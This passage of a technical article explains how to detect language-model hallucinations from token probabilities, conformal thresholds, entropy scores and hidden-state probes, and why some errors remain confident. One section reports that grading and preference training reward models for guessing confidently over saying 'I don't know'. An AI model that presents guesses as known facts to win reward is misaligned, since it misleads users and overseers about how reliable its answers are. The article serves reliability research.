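The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a person reviews every flagged answer and always spots the errors. Count each review as a loss of 1 and each false answer that reaches a user as a loss of k. With no detector, the 100 false answers give a total loss of 100k. Reviewing everything gives a loss of 1,000. Using the threshold gives a loss of 250 for the reviews plus 30k for the errors that pass.

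The score is worth using at this threshold only if k is between 3.6 and 25. Below 3.6, having no detector costs less, and above 25, reviewing every answer costs less. If a missed error costs 100 times as much as a review (k = 100), for instance, it is better to review every answer, or to change the threshold so that more answers are flagged and very few errors pass.

One can apply the same reasoning to each possible threshold on the first set of answers and keep the one with the lowest total loss. The sample should have the same proportion of false answers as real use. If it contains extra false answers to make the measurement more precise, one has to weight the true and false answers back to their real proportions before adding up the losses.

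### Conformal thresholds

A conformal method sets the threshold by rank and can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. To keep the rate at or below 10%, the method sorts the risk scores of 100 true answers that played no part in choosing the score, from lowest to highest, and flags a new answer only if its risk is higher than the 91st. A new true answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions before, between or after the sorted scores. Ten of these positions are above the 91st score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/101, or 9.9%.

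For n true answers and a limit of α, the threshold is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counted from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds for any score, including all three statistics, and for answers of any length. It requires that new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers, so a change of model or prompt cancels it. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the threshold from one particular set may do slightly better or worse.

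The same method can limit missed errors if it is calibrated on false answers instead. This takes more labelling, because false answers are usually rarer. Guaranteeing that no more than 5% of errors are missed, without flagging every answer, requires at least 19 false answers.

A guarantee doesn't improve a weak score's ability to separate true answers from false ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, catching 95% of the false answers with a score whose AUROC is 0.75 means also flagging about three quarters of the true ones.

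### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also use true answers for calibration, but they work with the entropy of each token:

1. Collect answers that a person or a judging model has labelled as free of hallucination, and pool the entropies of all their tokens.
2. For any entropy z, let F(z) be the share of the pooled tokens with an entropy of z or less.
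3. For a new answer, find the average token entropy and the maximum token entropy.
4. Compute the Calibrated Entropy Score, CES = √(F(average) × F(maximum)).

If each of the other six tokens in the Sydney sentence had a single competitor, the average entropy is about 0.28 and the maximum is 0.90. If 70% of the pooled tokens have an entropy of at most 0.28 and 95% have at most 0.90, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or 0.82. CES combines a measure of the worst token with an average over all tokens, much like combining the minimum token probability with perplexity, though it uses none of the three statistics itself.

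Villani and colleagues tested it on eight question-answering datasets with ten models, including some available only through an API. They report that it did better than other methods that need only a single answer and its output probabilities, and about as well as methods that sample several answers.

They also prove a limit on false alarms. Let μ₀ be the average token entropy in true answers. The engineer picks a higher value μ and flags an answer if its CES is above √F(μ). For a true answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of d tokens, the chance of a false alarm is then at most

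exp(−2n(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²)

This limit is only useful for long answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and μ set 0.5 above μ₀, the limit drops below 5% at about 800 tokens. If the entropies come from a list of the 20 most likely tokens, log 20 replaces log d, and 54 tokens are enough. For a seven-token answer like the Sydney sentence, the limit is 68% even with the short list. The actual rate of false alarms may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

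The proof also assumes that the token entropies in a true answer are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly correct but expect it to hold approximately. A conformal threshold on CES would avoid both this assumption and the dependence on length.

For calibration, under the same assumption, 200 true answers are enough to estimate every value of F to within 0.10 with a probability of at least 96%. If the answers aren't labelled true or false, one can estimate F from the tokens of all answers. If false answers contribute 10% of the tokens, this adds at most another 0.10 to the error.

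### Learning a combination of scores

With enough labelled answers, one can train a classifier to combine several scores. The simplest is logistic regression, which for the three statistics would be

log(q / (1 − q)) = b − w₁ log m + w₂ log R − w₃ log P + w₄ log n

Here q is the estimated probability that the answer is false, m is the minimum token probability, R is the maximum rank, P is the joint probability and n is the number of tokens. Training fits b and the weights w₁ to w₄ to the labels. Including n lets the classifier correct for the effect of length on the other three measures. Under greedy decoding, log R is always zero, so the rank has no effect.

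If q is well calibrated, the rule for flagging an answer simplifies to q > 1/k. If the base rate changes, b needs to change too. For example, when the share of false answers falls from 10% to 5%, b should fall by 0.75, provided that the distribution of scores stays the same among true answers and among false answers.

Combining scores may help only a little, because they overlap. Gabriel and Wang gained little by adding agreement among samples to first-token confidence, and the minimum and joint probabilities are more closely related than those two. A trained detector can also fail on unfamiliar text, as HaluProbe's did when Wang and colleagues applied it to a different dataset. The combination is worth using only if it is clearly better than the best single score on the second set of answers.

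### What to do with a flagged answer

The system can withhold a flagged answer and tell the user that it doesn't know. In the example with 1,000 answers, this lowers the error rate among the answers shown from 10% to 4%, but also withholds 180 correct ones. Mittal and Mittal point out that two detectors that withhold the same share of answers may withhold answers to different kinds of questions. The test should therefore report false alarms separately for each important topic or group of users.

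Passing the flagged questions to a stronger model reduces errors only if that model gets more of them right than the first model did. The first model answered 72% of these 250 questions correctly. If the stronger model gets 90% right, the errors among them fall from 70 to 25, and the total falls from 100 to 55. If it gets only 70% right, the errors among them rise to 75 and the total rises to 105, at a higher cost.

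Another option is to search for relevant documents and have the same model answer again with the documents in its prompt. The same calculation applies. The new prompt changes the token probabilities, so the second answer needs its own threshold.

Human review is the most expensive response. In the example, a reviewer reads 250 answers to find 70 errors, or about 3.6 answers for each error. A second automatic check of the flagged answers can shorten the reviewer's queue. Drawing ten samples per answer for semantic entropy takes 10,000 extra generations for all 1,000 answers, but 2,500 for the flagged ones. The second check can't catch the 30 errors that the first one missed, because those answers were never flagged.

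### Watching for changes

After launch, the share of answers flagged is easy to monitor because measuring it needs no labels. In the example it should stay close to 25%. If it rises to 35%, the base rate may have tripled from 10% to 30%. But a model update might also have made true answers less predictable, so that the threshold flags 31% of them instead of 20%. Both changes produce the same flag rate, so someone has to label a new sample to tell which one happened.

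That sample should include answers that passed, because missed errors may increase without changing the flag rate. At the original error rate of 4%, 100 such answers would contain about four errors, too few to detect anything but a large change.

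## False statements that the model finds likely

Some false answers will pass any threshold that lets most true answers through, because the model gives them a higher probability than it gives to many true ones. The three statistics measure how well an answer fits what the model learned from its training text, and a false statement can fit that very well.

### How a common error gets a good score

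Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in a huge collection of text, whether or not the text is true.

Suppose 1,000 passages in the training text state how much of their brains people use. In 900 of them the answer is the myth of ten percent, in 80 it is correctly "all", and in 20 it is something else. If the model gives "ten" a probability of q, its average loss on the choice between "ten" and anything else is

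−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when q = 0.9, which is the share of passages with the myth. A model that gave the myth a probability of only 0.10 would have a loss of 2.08, so further training would push it back towards 0.9. The two answers might then have these token probabilities:

| Token | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| use | 0.97 | 0.97 |
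| ten / all | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| percent | 0.99 | – |
| of | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| their | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| brains | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| . | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| **Minimum token probability** | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| **Maximum token rank** | 1 | 2 |
| **Joint probability** | 0.696 | 0.063 |

The false answer looks less like an error than the true one on all three statistics, and greedy decoding would always produce it. It also looks much less like an error than the false Sydney sentence, which had a minimum token probability of 0.30 and a joint probability of 0.222. A threshold strict enough to flag the false answer would also flag the true one.

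### Falsehoods learned from the training text

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) measures how often models repeat false beliefs that are common among people. In the OpenHalDet results for Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity detects errors much less well on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. One would expect this gap if models learn misconceptions from text, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two question sets also differ in other ways.

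In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a false answer with abnormally high confidence a "delusion". They found delusions in several model families and sizes, and they link them to noise in the training data and to the way training proceeds. Further training and asking the model to reconsider both worked less well against delusions than against other hallucinations.

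True training text can also make false statements likely. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) called this an associated hallucination and measured how common it is. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 statements based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated.

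By this test, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. The share was higher for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors, so about three in ten errors were associated. Among the least-viewed subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were other errors. Since people often ask about well-known subjects, associated errors may make up more than 16% of errors in real use.

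Existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated errors. After being trained to decline questions it would get wrong, the model declined 82% of the questions behind other errors and 33% of those behind associated errors.

### Errors on questions that the model can answer

A model can also give a false answer with high probability when it gives the right one under a different prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases as follows:

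1. Ask the model a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. Keep the question only if all six answers are correct.
2. Ask it again under a different prompt, with greedy decoding. One prompt imitates a child who wants help with a school project. Another describes a student who only needs to pass a test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
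3. Measure the certainty of each answer in three ways: the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy.
4. Find the threshold that best separates equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and count the wrong answers on the certain side of it.

The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families and had 7 to 27 billion parameters. Between 10% and 40% of their wrong answers counted as certain. For example, the instruction-tuned Llama correctly named hydrogen chloride as the gas that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, but under the child's prompt it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98.

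Misspelled or childlike prompts might exaggerate the problem, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more neutral prompts, such as polite requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The models had answered every question correctly six times, but with these prompts they got 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions and 7% to 11% of the Natural Questions wrong. Across models and certainty measures, 9% to 43% of these errors had high certainty. For Mistral, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the share was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions. High-certainty errors therefore affected about 1% of the TriviaQA questions that Mistral could answer and about 4% of the Natural Questions.

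These high-certainty errors recur across prompts more often than they would by chance. When Simhi and colleagues compared two prompts on Natural Questions, on average 26% to 41% of the high-certainty errors that occurred under either prompt occurred under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 5% to 14%.

However, "high certainty" is relative in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. Its examples include answers with first-token probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, which a detector based on minimum token probability could well flag.

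The study also counts some correct answers as errors. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma answers "species richness", which is the standard term. Another question is who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The study accepts June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and counts Molly Parker as a hallucination, although she played the role in the 2018 remake.

Labelling mistakes like these tend to fall in the high-certainty group, because correct answers usually have high probabilities. A manual check in *HACK* found that one of 40 answers labelled as errors was correct. If 2.5% of all answers labelled as errors are correct, and these mislabelled answers all have high certainty, they make up an eighth of a high-certainty group that contains 20% of the labelled errors. Removing them would lower the rates of high-certainty error, but such errors would still occur.

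### Errors that follow from an earlier one

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so one error can make the next one likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) presents three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer followed by a false explanation. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore reject most of these claims, but still produced them when they fitted an answer already given.

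Suppose someone asks a model whether 7,919 is prime, which it is. The model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45, and writes "No". It then adds a false explanation of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The minimum for the whole answer is 0.55, the probability of "No". A detector that scores each sentence separately would give the explanation a minimum of 0.95 and pass it, although the explanation makes the wrong answer more convincing.

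Snel and Oh found the same pattern within single phrases, where only the first false token tended to have a low probability. Simhi and colleagues also observed that the model is often very certain of later tokens whether the answer is right or wrong, so they used only the first token.

The first error may also come from the user. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes how a false premise or repeated wrong answers in a prompt strengthen the association with a false output. None of the three statistics can detect the user's error, because it is in the prompt rather than the answer, and every token of the false answer may be likely.

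### Low probability without error

Some questions have several right answers. If someone asks for a prime number below 12, a model might give 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 a probability of 0.20 each. All five are correct, yet each has a lower minimum token probability than the Sydney sentence. If the model samples its answer, a correct answer could also have a rank of 5.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares uncertainty scores on questions with one right answer and questions with several. Correct answers had higher uncertainty when the question had several right answers, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. A detector produces more false alarms on such questions, as it does for rare but correct names.

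A model can give a high probability to one answer even when the question is vague. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify the sport. A model may assume one sport and give that champion a high probability. In a real case, Gemma gave a probability of 0.89 to its answer to a question about *Lost in Space*, though the question didn't indicate which series the user meant. In *Why Don't You Know?*, answers to ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty than wrong answers did. Sampling several answers didn't solve this, because all the samples could rest on the same interpretation. For some models, asking them to state their confidence worked better.

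One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* proposes generating plausible interpretations of the question instead of answers. It argues that variation among answers also depends on what the model has learned, which can hide or exaggerate the ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors from uncertainty. But its method needs training questions labelled for ambiguity, and all its data are in English. The problem matters most where users describe things loosely and errors have serious consequences, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) addresses it for medical questions.

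### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Models would produce falsehoods even if their training text contained none. Kalai and Vempala prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays.

Here, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often those statements occur in the source of its training text, rather than how often answers are right.

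The proof relies on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement from the source is one that the training text didn't contain. The Good–Turing method estimates it as the share of training statements that occur exactly once. If a training set has 1,000 statements about birthdays and 200 of them occur only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new. A calibrated model must therefore also produce new statements about 20% of the time. But the training text gives no clue to which of 365 dates is right for a person it doesn't mention, so nearly all the new statements will be false. In outline, the result is

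hallucination rate ≥ share of statements seen once − miscalibration − error terms

*Innovation* (2026) restates the bound with its assumptions, which are that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. With at most K true statements, n training examples and a set U of unseen statements, the error term is of order Kn/|U|. It shrinks to K/|U| if the unseen statements also have equal expected probabilities. For birthdays, K/|U| is about 1/365. A weaker version of the theorem allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, up to a fixed factor.

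Real facts often violate the second assumption. Given only a person's name, a model can guess their native language more easily than their birthday, so it can be right about the native language of someone it has no record of.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound can't be much higher. They describe a calibrated procedure that memorises the training facts and mixes them with random unseen statements, and its hallucination rate is close to the share of statements seen once. Calibration therefore doesn't force errors about facts that appear many times in the training text. An uncalibrated model could avoid all false statements, for instance by only repeating true statements from its training text.

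The theorem sets a lower bound on how often a calibrated model produces false statements, but it doesn't limit how well they can be detected. In the birthday example, detection might even be easy. The model would give each date a probability of about 0.003 for a person absent from its training data, while a birthday that appeared there many times would have a probability near 1. The minimum token probability would separate guesses from memorised facts, and only one guess in 365 would be right. The errors the theorem describes are therefore quite unlike the brain myth, which has a high probability because of false text in the training data.

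### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and others, extends the analysis to models that can answer "I don't know", and argues that training and grading reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 points more on average than abstaining. If tests deducted three points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

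*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about training on human preferences. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible made-up answer can earn a higher reward than "I don't know."

A guess may still have a low probability, which makes it easier to detect, but rewards can also raise that probability. Suppose three answers have a 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 chance of being right, and the model assigns them those probabilities. If it samples, it scores 0.345 points on average (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). If it always gives the first answer, it scores 0.40. Training that only maximised the score would push the first answer's probability towards 1, even though that answer would still be wrong 60% of the time. Real training may not go that far, but any movement in this direction makes guesses look more like known facts.

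### Calibration after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Simhi and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 technical report of 2023 noted poor calibration after post-training, and they found the same in smaller models. About 20% of Mistral's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In Mistral-Instruct, the post-trained version, about 20% of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

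Post-training can worsen calibration without making errors harder to detect, since it may hardly change how right and wrong answers rank by confidence. The results in *HACK* allow a rough check of this because the paper uses a separate certainty threshold for each model. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the certain side of that threshold.

| Certainty measure | Questions | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
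|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

With first-token probability, the post-trained model did slightly worse on one question set and better on the other. With semantic entropy, it did worse on both, possibly because post-training makes a model repeat the same answer more often. An engineer who switches from a base model to its post-trained version therefore needs a new threshold, but the probabilities may rank answers about as well as before. The comparison is only approximate because the two versions made different errors.

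Post-trained models also differ greatly in how consistently they repeat an answer. Richard Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three of them about 6,100 questions on companies' financial reports. He then drew eight more answers from each model to every question it had got wrong and to a random 1,500 it had got right, and weighted the results to represent the full set. By this estimate, Qwen3 8B would give the same answer all eight times for 82% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B for 36%. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Without results from the base versions, one can't tell how much of this comes from post-training.

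### Errors that the model repeats

Likelihood still ranks many errors correctly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeats from other errors. They counted an error as repeated if all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Another language model judged which answers were wrong.

They then tested several detectors on each group, with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. In the table below, a probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's hidden states. The AUROCs are averages over the four models and both question sets.

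| Detector | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.563 | 0.754 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.664 | 0.788 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.749 | 0.886 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.807 | 0.909 |

Semantic entropy was much better than likelihood at detecting the other errors but worse than guessing on the repeated ones. The poor result on repeated errors follows almost directly from their definition. If 15 samples agree with the greedy answer, a second set will usually agree too, and no correct answer can look more consistent. Likelihood's score fell less, but at 0.563 it was of little use on repeated errors.

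The number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models got larger, while other errors became much rarer. If the trend continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and both likelihood and sampling will look worse at detecting errors in newer models.

Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in the training data cause some repeated errors, but they leave the causes to future work. One of their results is evidence against misconceptions as the main cause. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. If most of these errors came from widely shared text, the two models should have more of them in common, although the overlap may be low partly because the larger model has learned more.

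The low overlap makes a second model useful. Tan and colleagues had another model process the question and answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. The average AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.807 to 0.864 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and from 0.749 to 0.828 when they were trained on the other.

### Can hidden states reveal confident errors?

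Wang tested this directly on the financial questions, using only answers that were the same in all eight resamples. The models reasoned step by step and ended with a number. Wang counted the number as correct if it was within 2% of the reference, after allowing for different units. His probe is a logistic regression on hidden states from two thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the generated tokens.

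He compared the probe with four scores from the model's output: the average log-probability of all tokens, the average and the minimum log-probability of the final answer, and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The table gives the AUROC of the probe and of the best of the four scores.

| Model | Unanimous answers (wrong) | Best output score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2,503 (1,137) | 0.615 | 0.766 |
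| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,085 (329) | 0.550 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2,141 (861) | 0.624 | 0.755 |

The probe's lead was statistically significant for all three models. It was largest for calculation errors, where the model found the right numbers but computed the wrong result, and for answers with the wrong sign. If a reviewer could check only 20% of all Qwen3's answers, ranking them by the probe would catch 40% of the confident errors, compared with 23% when ranking by the model's own judgement.

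A baseline of 0.5 is too low for these AUROCs. When Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3 with random parameters, the probe still reached 0.625 in a pilot test, because superficial features of the text partly predict errors. A probe that used only the states before the first answer token also reached 0.70 to 0.73 on the confident answers. Much of what the probes detect therefore seems to relate to the question, perhaps its difficulty, rather than the particular answer.

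The probe also failed to transfer. When it was trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output scores. Even a probe trained on the second set had no clear advantage on confident answers there, but with only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, the test was too small to show whether it had one.

In *HACK*, probes likewise worked better than certainty scores on errors that models made despite being able to answer correctly. Cheang and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether it is true. For example, the model recalls a link between Obama and Chicago both when it correctly completes a sentence about where he studied and when it wrongly completes one about where he was born.

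The two positions are compatible because the studies concern different errors. A miscalculation or a lapse under an unusual prompt may leave traces in the hidden states that a correct answer doesn't, but a falsehood that the model learned as fact may leave none. Probes also require access to the hidden states, which customers of a commercial API don't have.

Checking an answer against a source doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A neuroscience textbook contradicts the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, whatever probability the model assigns it. But the check works only if the source covers the claim and is correct, and a web search may return pages that repeat the myth.
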